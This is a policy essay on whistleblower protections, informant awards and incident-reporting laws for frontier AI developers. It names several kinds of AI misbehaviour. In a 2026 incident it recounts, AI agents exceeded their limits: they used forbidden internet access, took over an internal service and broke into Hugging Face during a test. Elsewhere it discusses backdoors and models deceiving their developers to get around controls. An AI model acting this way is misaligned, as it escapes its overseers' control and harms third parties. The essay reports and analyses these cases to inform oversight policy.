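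SB 53 covers the fewest people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. A contractor, or an engineer whose job doesn't involve safety incidents, would have to rely on other laws for protection.

The California law's rules on internal reporting are stronger. A large developer must let covered employees report anonymously, give the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation, and send summaries to its officers and directors every quarter, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). If the report accuses an officer or director, the company need not send that person the summary. This would matter to someone who suspected that a model was secretly loyal to an executive. Employers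 must also tell staff about their rights, which Luskin counts among the law's useful features (*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, 2025).

California is also stricter than the federal bill about contracts. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make any agreement that would stop a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Under the federal bill, no contract can waive the employee's rights, and nobody has to go through arbitration first. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that the bill doesn't forbid companies to discourage reporting, and they want it to, as an SEC rule does in finance. They are right, because an employee who believes an unenforceable agreement is binding will keep quiet anyway.

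### An employee who suspects a theft

Suppose a network engineer at a frontier developer investigates a slow connection and finds that a colleague has copied several terabytes from the servers that hold the model weights. She tells her manager, who says the transfer was routine and asks her to drop it. She doesn't believe him and wants to tell the FBI.

SB 53 may not cover an employee whose job is to keep the network running. If it does, she could argue that leaving the model's weights exposed creates a catastrophic risk, but she would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger was specific and substantial. It would be easier to argue that the developer has violated the Act, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they protect unreleased weights, and to follow it. For example, if the framework requires two people to approve any copying of the weights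 and the records list only one approval for a copy, she could report that specific violation.

California's older whistleblower law would probably help her more. Section 1102.5 of the state's labour code covers employees in any job who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of state or federal law, and state courts have applied it to reports about fellow employees. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime, so she could report it to the FBI or her manager without estimating how many deaths a stolen model might cause.

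She would have a harder time in New York, because section 740 covers the employer's activities, policies and practices. A colleague's theft is none of these, although the manager's decision to ignore it might be. She has already made the good-faith effort to tell her employer that is usually required before going to a public body. Exceptions to this requirement include cases where an employee reasonably fears that someone will destroy the evidence. The RAISE Act helps indirectly by adding legal duties whose breach she could report.

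The EU Whistleblower Directive would protect an engineer in Paris who reported a breach of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to keep them adequately secure. She could skip her managers and use the anonymous reporting tool that the European Commission's AI Office opened in November 2025. If the authorities took no appropriate action within three months, or up to six in some cases, she could go public and keep her protection. She could go public immediately if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the public was in imminent danger. An engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office the same report, but European law would do little to protect her job.

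The federal bill fits her case best. It defines an "AI security vulnerability" as a failure or lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. She wouldn't need to show that a theft had happened, that anyone would get hurt or that her employer had broken a law, and the protection wouldn't depend on her job. She would keep it even if she made an honest mistake, as long as her belief was reasonable. However, the definition covers only systems at or above the state of the art at the time of the lapse, which might exclude an older model that was still dangerous. The bill also protects only "lawful" acts, so copying the weights as proof could leave her without protection.

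An employee dismissed for reporting would still have to wait for a remedy. She would complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a jury in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days.

### Whether the remedies are large enough

Much of an AI researcher's income is stock, so the value of double back pay depends on whether back pay includes stock. Suppose the engineer would have earned $300,000 in salary and $700,000 in newly vested stock during the year it takes her to win. She gets $2.0 million if the stock is included and $600,000 if it isn't. The smaller amount is less than she lost, so she would have to recover the rest as damages. Gitau and colleagues say that the case law on unvested equity is unsettled and recommend naming equity in the bill.

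They also recommend fining the company up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue for each violation, which would be up to $50 million for a developer with annual revenue of $5 billion. Paying the engineer $2.0 million would cost that developer only 0.04 per cent of its revenue, a small price for keeping a theft quiet. Their proposal to imprison managers who retaliate is riskier, since a manager who faces prison has more reason to hide why someone lost a job.

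The reason for a dismissal is difficult to prove. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the company can show otherwise. Some employees who expect to be dismissed might report to gain this protection, but the company could still rebut the presumption with records from before the report.

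Employees on work visas have more to lose, because dismissal may force them to leave the country. The bill doesn't mention immigration status, and Gitau and colleagues would add it. They would also let a court order relief as soon as there is reasonable cause to believe that the employer has retaliated. Early relief would help visa holders more than a payment two years later, when they may already have had to leave.

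The bill covers only employees and contractors, so it also leaves out outside evaluators. A METR researcher who found that a developer had hidden a test result would not be protected, because they would have no employment contract with that developer. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone to whom a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. This small change would cover some of the people most likely to notice a concealed safety failure.

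### The "catastrophic" threshold

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain behaviour by a model, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. If an employee expected a model to help someone poison 30 people, that risk would fall below the threshold.

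Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal bill's standard, a "substantial and specific danger", which has no minimum number of victims. US law has used this standard for decades to protect government employees. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe before someone may speak. But courts do consider how likely, imminent and serious the harm is. An employee who found signs of a backdoor but didn't know what it did might struggle to show that the danger was specific.

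One argument for the high threshold is that it fits the rest of *California SB 53* (2025), which concerns the same large risks and, in its findings, calls for developers to take care in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks. A high threshold also discourages employees from turning ordinary disagreements about a product into legal claims, and it may have made the law easier to pass. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, Anthropic supported an earlier version of the bill, while the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed it.

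The law protects employees who report violations of the Act as well as those who report catastrophic risks, as Booth (2025) notes in *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers*. Employees can report any violation, however few people it endangers. Critics sometimes describe the law too narrowly, as Sayidali and colleagues do when they write that it protects safety disclosures only above the threshold. The threshold also refers to potential harm, so employees don't have to wait until 50 people have died to report a risk.

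Protection for reporting a compromise, though, shouldn't depend on the number of victims. The engineer who found the transfer can't know who has the weights or what they will do with them. An accomplice to the theft might know, but the engineer is much more likely to come forward. A better law would explicitly protect any employee who reports theft of weights or tampering with a model, whatever the expected harm. The federal bill already does this for security lapses that could lead to theft. It doesn't mention tampering, so someone who reported a backdoor would have to rely on the bill's protection for reporting breaches of federal law or on its substantial-danger clause.

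The bill protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. Gitau and colleagues argue that this wording would make the employee prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. A company that had only held two meetings about a suspected backdoor could claim to have responded. They propose deleting the phrase and extending the bill to cover breaches of state AI law, since reporting a violation of SB 53 would not by itself give a researcher federal protection.

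### The position in Congress

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They say the amendment extends protection to contractors, although the original bill already covered independent contractors. Another bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions.

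By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had also made three broader proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the California and New York protections should survive.

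A specialised regulator would give employees a better place to report, since it ought to understand what stolen weights or a backdoor could do. The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside the companies. An employee worried about a transfer of weights could then confide in a federal official with the relevant expertise, which would avoid the legal problem of confiding in a private group such as METR. Most of the Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, an employee who suspects a theft would do best to see a lawyer before telling anyone outside the company.

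## Paying employees who report

Anti-retaliation laws limit what employees lose by reporting, while an award can leave them better off. The best-known awards come from the SEC, the US securities regulator, under a programme Congress created in 2010 after the financial crisis.

### How a securities award works

To qualify for an SEC award, an informant must voluntarily provide original information, meaning facts or analysis of their own that the SEC doesn't already have. Information counts as voluntary if the informant provides it before the SEC or certain other authorities ask them about the subject. It must also lead to a successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*, the agency posts a notice of each such case, and informants have 90 days to claim an award. The award is 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected,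 which may be much less than the amount ordered.

*A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) cites the brokerage Merrill Lynch, which paid $415 million in 2016 to settle a case about misusing customers' money. Two years later the SEC awarded three insiders $83 million, 20 per cent of the settlement.

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains what moves an award within the range. The award can rise if the informant provided important information, helped with the investigation or reported inside the company first. It can fall if the informant delayed unreasonably, took part in the wrongdoing or interfered with the company's own reporting system. If the maximum award would be $5 million or less and none of those negative factors applies, the informant normally gets the full 30 per cent. In fiscal year 2025 the SEC cut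 eight awards for delay and four because the informant had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

The totals vary a lot from year to year. The 2024 figures come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). The 2026 figures, which the SEC published on 16 November, come from Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026).

| Fiscal year (to 30 September) | Total awarded | Individual awards | Average |
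|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Over $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | Over $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | Over $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

The programme has awarded more than $2.4 billion since it began. A few very large awards, including one of $279 million in 2023, account for much of that, so the average award is a poor estimate of what a typical informant receives.

Most claimants receive nothing. In 2025 the SEC made awards to 48 people and refused 275, a success rate of about 15 per cent. An employee with first-hand evidence would have better odds, since the SEC refused some claimants because its staff had never used their information. Even a successful claim can pay nothing. One informant in 2025 explained complicated transactions to investigators, identified witnesses and saved them a great deal of time, but got no payment because the SEC had collected nothing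 in the case. The fund that pays the awards held $318.5 million at the end of that year, but the law gave the SEC no way to use it for someone whose case had produced no money.

Awards also depend on how much the government chooses to enforce. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in the 2026 fiscal year, of which $235 million counted as already paid in another case. Even if the SEC collected the rest and informants had prompted every case, their awards could total at most $258 million.

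Delay reduces the award's value further. To someone who discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, a $3 million award paid in five years is worth about $1.9 million today. A dismissed employee may need the money much sooner.

### Whether money brings in reports

The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed more of them than either the SEC or the companies' auditors. In health care, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries.

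Health care differs from other industries because the US government pays many of the bills. Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows of fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, often 15 to 25 per cent. The gap between 41 and 14 per cent suggests that the money matters, but health-care fraud may also be easier for employees to notice. The sample also could not include fraud that nobody exposed.

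Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos came closer to isolating the effect of rewards by studying federal appeals court rulings that reinterpreted the False Claims Act. These rulings changed how much informants could expect to earn, for reasons that had little to do with the amount of fraud. When expected rewards rose, informants filed more lawsuits. The government also spent longer investigating them, and a larger share were settled or joined by the government. If higher rewards had mainly attracted weak claims, that share should have fallen.

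Money could still put off people who would have reported out of conscience, as Feldman and Lobel's survey experiment suggested. Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo tested this in a laboratory, where participants could report law-breaking that benefited a firm at the public's expense. Rewards made reporting much more likely and did little to displace the desire for others' approval. But when the public knew little about the harm, the prospect of public judgment made participants less willing to report. This is discouraging for AI, since few people outside the industry would understand why a backdoor is dangerous.

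Beri and Baker cite Wallmeier's 2023 review of such experiments, which found that rewards increase reporting overall, although the results on moral motives conflict. They also cite a study of 26 people who exposed drug companies. These informants could expect a large payment under the False Claims Act, but said they were motivated mainly by integrity, justice and altruism. People tend to describe their own motives generously, and the study could not include anyone the money had discouraged from reporting. Still, it shows that a large reward doesn't drive away everyone who wants to think of themselves as honest.

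It is harder to tell whether awards reduce wrongdoing. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Issue Brief* calls the SEC programme's effect on violations understudied. The research it draws on indicates less fraud in financial reporting, less insider trading and stronger compliance programmes. This evidence all comes from industries where the government can collect large sums, so it is better evidence that large awards work than that paying a percentage of the money collected would produce large awards elsewhere.

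### Awards for exposing cartels

In 2025 the US Justice Department's antitrust division began offering awards to people who report cartels. It had no authority to pay them itself, so it made an agreement with the Postal Service, which can pay informants. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) explains that an informant can receive 15 to 30 per cent of a criminal fine of more than $1 million if the crime affected the Postal Service.

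The division announced its first award, of $1 million, in January 2026. EBLOCK, an online auction platform for used cars, had bought a company that was rigging bids and had failed to stop the bid rigging promptly. EBLOCK agreed to pay a criminal fine of $3.28 million. Thirty per cent of that, the programme's maximum, is $984,000, slightly less than the award. According to Morrison Foerster's *Antitrust Division Awards First $1 Million Whistleblower Payout*, the division did not explain its calculation. Morgan Lewis treats the award as the 30 per cent maximum, and rounding up by $16,000 is the simplest explanation. A base of about $3.33 million would also produce a $1 million award, but neither law firm mentions any payment by EBLOCK beyond the fine.

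The required link to the Postal Service was easy to establish because the conspirators had mailed documents connected with the scheme. An AI programme might also start by using another agency's power to pay, which would be quicker than waiting for Congress. It would need a different agency, though, because copying model weights over a network doesn't involve the mail.

Omeed Assefi, a senior official in the division, said the programme had produced a "frenzy" of potential informants, but he gave no figures and had an obvious interest in promoting the programme. He also said that companies now have to report to the division before their own employees do. That claim is more convincing, because a company that waits can lose its place in the queue for leniency.

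### The chip smuggling bill

The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would apply the SEC's approach to export controls, including those that keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. Two members of the House of Representatives introduced a version in December 2025, and the Senate passed its bill on 20 May 2026. After that vote, the bill still needed House approval and the president's signature.

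Under the Senate's text, an informant gets 10 to 30 per cent of the fine that the Commerce Department collects. An earlier version applied only to penalties above $1 million, but this one has no minimum. Foreigners can qualify, which is essential because most smuggling happens abroad. The department has 60 days to decide whether a tip is credible and, if it is, to open an investigation. It must then update the informant at least every 90 days. These deadlines respond to the delays common in award programmes. As Grunewald argues, few insiders will risk a career for a payment that may take a decade to arrive.

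Under the bill, the department "may" pay an award but doesn't have to, although any award it pays must be at least 10 per cent. The early American and European leniency policies showed that few people come forward when the terms depend on an official's discretion. Congress could easily remove this doubt by changing "may" to "shall".

The awards could be very large because export fines can reach twice the value of the goods. A shipment of chips worth $100 million could lead to a $200 million fine and an award of $20 million to $60 million. IAPS calculates that if the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had paid a $1 billion fine for making chips that ended up with Huawei, whoever exposed it could have earned $300 million.

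But many smugglers are small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. They may have no American assets to seize and too little money to pay a fine that matches the shipment's value. If so, the informant gets little or nothing. Insiders sometimes report them anyway. In 2025 an anonymous tip led Singapore's police to arrest three people over servers worth $390 million.

### What California's penalties would pay

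The chip bill can offer large awards because the fines grow with the shipment. Penalties for frontier developers are much smaller. California's SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, lets only the state's attorney general seek them, and gives informants no share.

If California added awards of 10 to 30 per cent, an employee who exposed one violation would receive $100,000 to $300,000 from the maximum penalty of $1 million, and proportionally less from a smaller one. If it also copied the SEC's threshold, the employee would receive nothing, because the SEC pays awards only when penalties exceed $1 million.

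An employee of a frontier developer can easily lose more than that. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers. A $300,000 award would have covered about 15 per cent of it. For a 30 per cent award to match his equity, the state would have to collect $6.7 million, which would take at least seven violations. Some people have far more at stake. Beri and Baker cite OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that Meta offered several of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Such offers are surely exceptional, but the people who get them are also the most likely to understand a sophisticated backdoor.

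The employee in the earlier example, who had a one-in-five chance of payment, needed a reward of more than $3.0 million for reporting to make financial sense. That is ten times the largest reward that one SB 53 violation could provide.

Beri and Baker suggest paying AI informants more than 30 per cent of the penalty unless penalties are high enough to make up for a smaller share. A higher percentage would not help much with a $1 million penalty, because even the entire amount is only half of what Kokotajlo risked. Raising the penalty would help more. If the maximum were $50 million, an award of 10 to 30 per cent would be $5 million to $15 million.

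A reward set as a percentage of the money collected would fail in some of the most important cases. Suppose a contractor copies a model's weights for a foreign intelligence service, and the developer has followed its safety framework throughout. The developer has broken no rule in SB 53, the intelligence service will not pay a fine, and the contractor probably can't. An employee who reports the plan before any file leaves the building has done something even more valuable, but there may be even less to collect.

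### Setting the award another way

Suppose the network engineer who found that a colleague had copied the weights loses her job for reporting it, along with three more years of stock worth $700,000 a year. The table shows what she would receive under several payment designs. The fixed sum and the cost of training the model are invented.

| Basis of the award | State collects a $1 million penalty | Nobody pays a penalty |
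|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty | $100,000 to $300,000 | $0 |
| The same, with the SEC's threshold | $0 | $0 |
| Fixed award for evidence that confirms a theft | $3 million | $3 million |
| 1 per cent of the $500 million cost of training the model | $5 million | $5 million |
| Lost equity | $2.1 million | $2.1 million |

A fixed award has the great advantage that an employee can know the amount before she decides whether to report. An authority could also pay it as soon as investigators confirm the theft, without waiting for a trial. But a fixed award can be larger than the penalty, which would let a company and an employee profit from staging a minor violation together. This danger is much smaller for theft of model weights, because the thief faces prison as well as a fine. So fixed awards suit theft and tampering, while a percentage of the penalty is safer for breaches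 of reporting rules.

Scaling awards to the harm averted would direct the most money to the most valuable reports. The SEC Office of Inspector General (2026) set a modest precedent in April 2026, when it began offering cash to SEC employees whose disclosures about fraud, waste or mismanagement lead to significant savings. The award depends on verified savings and does not require a fine. But the law limits each award to $10,000 or 1 per cent of the savings, whichever is less.

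Nobody can verify the value of an attack that a stolen model would have made possible in the way an accountant can verify that the SEC has stopped paying for something it didn't need. The authority would instead have to use something measurable, such as the cost of training the model, and adjust it according to whether the weights had left the developer's network. Training cost is a crude measure, because a cheap model with no safeguards might do more harm than an expensive one, but neither the informant nor the developer can easily manipulate it after the event.

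Under this design, an employee might also delay reporting until the danger, and therefore the award, had grown. One remedy is to reduce awards for delay, as the SEC does. A stricter one would be to cut the award by 10 per cent for each week after the employee had good reason to suspect a theft, not counting time spent getting legal advice.

Unlike a bounty, compensation for lost equity reduces an employee's loss from reporting without giving her a profit. It gives the most to people who lose the most, in line with Givati's finding about rewards, and it may offend colleagues less than a bounty. The employee should not have to prove retaliation first. A fund could pay her when she loses the stock, then recover the money from the developer if a court later finds that the developer retaliated.

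If the engineer also holds $2 million of vested stock, and news of the theft reduces the company's value by 20 per cent, her report costs her $400,000 even if she keeps her job. The fund should therefore value shares at their price before the report and also cover the fall in her vested stock. For a private company, it could use the price at the most recent sale of shares. A contractor with no equity would get nothing under this design, so it works best alongside a fixed award. With both, the engineer would receive $5.1 million.

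### Who would pay

The SEC and the chip bill both finance awards from penalties. The SEC's fund paid informants $170 million in the 2025 fiscal year. California could not finance payments on that scale from its penalties. Even if it collected one maximum penalty every year, it could afford only one $3 million award every three years.

A levy on frontier developers would be more reliable. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the fund could pay for nine awards a year as large as the engineer's. A developer with $5 billion in annual revenue would pay 0.2 per cent of it. Honest developers would object to paying for the failures of others, but they would also benefit if an informant exposed a thief who was targeting one developer after another.

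A levy also avoids a problem that IAPS sees in the chip bill. The bill lets the Commerce Department spend money from the fund on general enforcement once it has paid all outstanding awards, and this could encourage the department to seek unjust penalties. IAPS would restrict the money to awards and the programme's core work. With a levy, the size of the fund wouldn't depend on how many companies the agency punished.

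Beri and Baker warn that developers could cite a very generous programme as a reason to resist audits, so they suggest extending awards gradually to more laws. Theft of weights would be a sensible first offence to cover, because the developer is usually the victim and has less reason to oppose the award.

### Objections from employers

If awards are a percentage of the penalty, a group has little reason to stage a violation, although employers worry that awards will turn staff into bounty hunters. In Grunewald's example, a $10 million penalty earns an informant at most $3 million, which leaves the conspirators at least $7 million worse off. An employee could still trick an employer into breaking the rules and leave it to pay the fine. Grunewald knows of no case of this in other successful programmes, and anyone who planned the violation should be ineligible for an award.

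A subtler form of the worry concerns people whose job is to find problems. The chip bill generally bars awards to compliance officials and internal auditors for what they learn in that role, since their employer already pays them to look. An AI law that copied this rule might exclude safety staff, the people SB 53 protects. One exception in the bill covers information that an official reported inside the company at least 120 days earlier, but that is far too long to wait when someone has stolen a model. Another covers conduct likely to cause significant financial harm. An AI version should extend it to physical harm and the theft of weights, so that safety staff could receive the award whenever the danger was urgent.

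A related complaint is that employees will bypass their managers and go straight to the government. According to IAPS, three-quarters of the SEC's whistleblowers in the 2021 fiscal year had tried internal channels first. The figure leaves out problems that companies resolved themselves, so it probably understates how often employees report internally first. The SEC encourages this by raising awards for people who report internally, and it can pay them even if the company then contacts the SEC itself. But these are financial companies, where the harm from delay is usually financial. An AI programme could borrow the seven-day rule from the draft leniency terms, so that an employee who tells the company first doesn't lose the award.

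The objection about trade secrets is stronger. Better evidence makes payment more likely, so an award gives employees a reason to copy confidential files. US law lets them show such material in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but it doesn't entitle them to take whatever they like. Under the chip bill, information obtained through a crime generally doesn't qualify for an award. An AI programme should also specify what evidence is enough. For a suspected theft of model weights, that might be the time of the transfer, the account involved and the file names. Investigators could check these on the developer's own systems, so the employee shouldn't need to copy the weights.

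The authority would also have to guard what it receives. A tip about stolen weights may describe how the developer stores them and which controls failed, which would be very useful to a second thief. The chip bill lets the Commerce Department share informants' material with foreign law enforcement agencies if it considers the agencies' assurances of confidentiality adequate. For AI tips, it would be safer to send foreign agencies only the names and dates they need for an arrest, and to keep the technical details on a system that few officials can open.

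## Getting companies to report their own compromises

An informant may know the time of a transfer and a few file names, but the developer has the logs, the test results and its own investigators' findings. It also has the most to lose by sharing them. Customers may leave, and investors may value the company less. People harmed by the incident can quote the report in a lawsuit, rivals learn which defences failed, and regulators who didn't know about the incident now have a reason to investigate.

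In 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, California's attorney general announced an investigation and members of Congress demanded records, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that silence from Meta and others did not mean they had none. Meta disclosed a containment failure days after the OpenAI incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

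### The 2023 breach of OpenAI's messages

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions. The New York Times revealed this in July 2024 and reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

OpenAI's executives told the board about the breach, and told employees at a staff meeting in April 2023. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also didn't tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the breach roughly 15 months after the staff did, and only because two people described it to the newspaper.

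OpenAI probably broke no reporting law. State data breach laws mainly concern personal information. The SEC's rule that listed companies must disclose important cyber incidents within four business days took effect only in December 2023, and OpenAI was not a listed company.

OpenAI's decision not to tell the public is easier to defend than its decision not to tell the FBI. An announcement could have encouraged other hackers, while a confidential call to the FBI would have done OpenAI very little harm. The FBI was also better able to judge who the hacker was. Even a hacker with no ties to a government could have sold the information to one.

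### The 2026 Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) adds that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew what | Who told whom |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report mentions no outside notice |
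| 27 June | OpenAI's responders traced suspicious network activity to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI told the software's maker, JFrog, about the vulnerability on 6 July |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken in between 11 and 13 July, but not whose it was | Hugging Face told local police, and told the public on 16 July |
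| 17 July | OpenAI knew of the breach only from Hugging Face's announcement | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its models were involved | OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July |

Once OpenAI made the connection, it quickly told Hugging Face and the public, but its earlier delay is more worrying. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken control of the internal service, and it concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp at the time how important the agents' messages were. If a reporting duty begins when "the company" knows something, a company could therefore dispute whose knowledge counts. The law should count what any employee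 responsible for safety or security knows.

According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but the spokesperson did not cite a legal duty to do so. In August, Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53.

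Arnold and Llerena reached a similar but less certain view. Only one category of incident in SB 53 does not require anyone to have been harmed. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. They thought the models might have met the first two conditions but found the third, increased risk, the hardest to satisfy. KQED overstated the exclusion for tests when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on another company.

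European rules might have applied. The code of practice for the EU AI Act, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. It is debatable whether this requirement covers an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI (2026) mentioned no regulator in its 21 July announcement.

Because disclosure was voluntary, OpenAI could also decide what outsiders examined. Mission Local reported that the outside investigators could study only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated and responded. The signs from May fell outside that period. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found these limits more alarming than the incident itself. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident from May that the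 company had not disclosed, in which agents had hijacked a German website.

### What the laws and bills require

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 both use California's definition of a critical safety incident, the event developers must report. The federal proposals define it more broadly. The table's entries for the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft, draw on Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Its entries for the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) draw on the bill's July text.

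| Law or bill | Must harm have occurred? | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, except for some deception by a model | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, with the same exception | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
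| Great American AI Act (draft) | No, but the draft omits deception by a model | 15 days | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | No, for tampering with or theft of weights, loss of control, and some deception | 72 hours | An under secretary of Commerce | $1 million per violation per day |

California and both federal proposals shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The revised version of the FRONTIER Act may differ from the July text.

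The harm requirement in SB 53 is a serious flaw. Developers must report theft of model weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovers a foreign intelligence service has copied its best model can lawfully say nothing to the state until somebody gets hurt, and by then it may be impossible to connect the injury to the theft. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to report stolen weights within 72 hours whether or not anyone was hurt, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Before passing SB 53, legislators narrowed it and cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

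The length of the deadline also matters. Suppose the duty had covered loss of control without harm, and that OpenAI knew enough to have to report on 5 July, when it found that agents had taken over the internal service. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, the day OpenAI told Hugging Face anyway. A report on 8 July might not have prevented the break-in, since an official would have had to understand it and act within three days, but it would have given an outsider the chance to ask why the tests had resumed.

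OpenAI could still have argued that it had not lost control, because the FRONTIER Act's July text doesn't define the term. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the break-in mainly as a security problem, and only later as misaligned behaviour by its models. A reporting duty should therefore depend on facts that engineers can see at once, such as a model reaching a network it was supposed to be cut off from. The company can explain the cause in a later report.

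None of these rules would clearly have covered the 2023 breach. The hacker took messages about research, while the FRONTIER Act's text on theft covers only model weights. A new training method could be as useful to a rival as a finished model, so the definition should include intrusions into systems that hold a developer's most sensitive research.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. This would cover another incident like the one at Hugging Face, but not someone stealing weights from OpenAI.

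### Making it cheaper to report than to hide

Even a well-written reporting duty depends on companies expecting to be caught if they ignore it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In August 2026 the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

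A hypothetical example shows how confidentiality and penalties work together. A developer finds that someone has copied its weights. It would lose $300 million in business and legal claims if the theft became public. It estimates a 20 per cent chance of that even if it stays silent, so silence has an expected cost of $60 million. Announcing the theft would cost the full $300 million. Reporting it confidentially to an agency might raise the chance of a leak to 30 per cent, for an expected cost of $90 million.

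The developer would pay a penalty for concealment only if the theft came out. If all reports were public, that penalty would have to exceed $1.2 billion to make reporting cheaper than staying silent. If reports were confidential, it would have to exceed only $150 million. SB 53's $1 million penalty would make almost no difference in either case, even if the law covered the theft. The daily penalty in the federal proposals would total more than $150 million after five months.

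California keeps reports confidential. Developers and members of the public file them through a secure portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that the reports are exempt from public-records requests and that the state publishes only an anonymised annual summary. The law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, also keeps trade secrets out of that summary. But anonymity may not protect companies much, because there are so few frontier developers. If the summary describes one theft of weights, journalists will have perhaps five companies to check.

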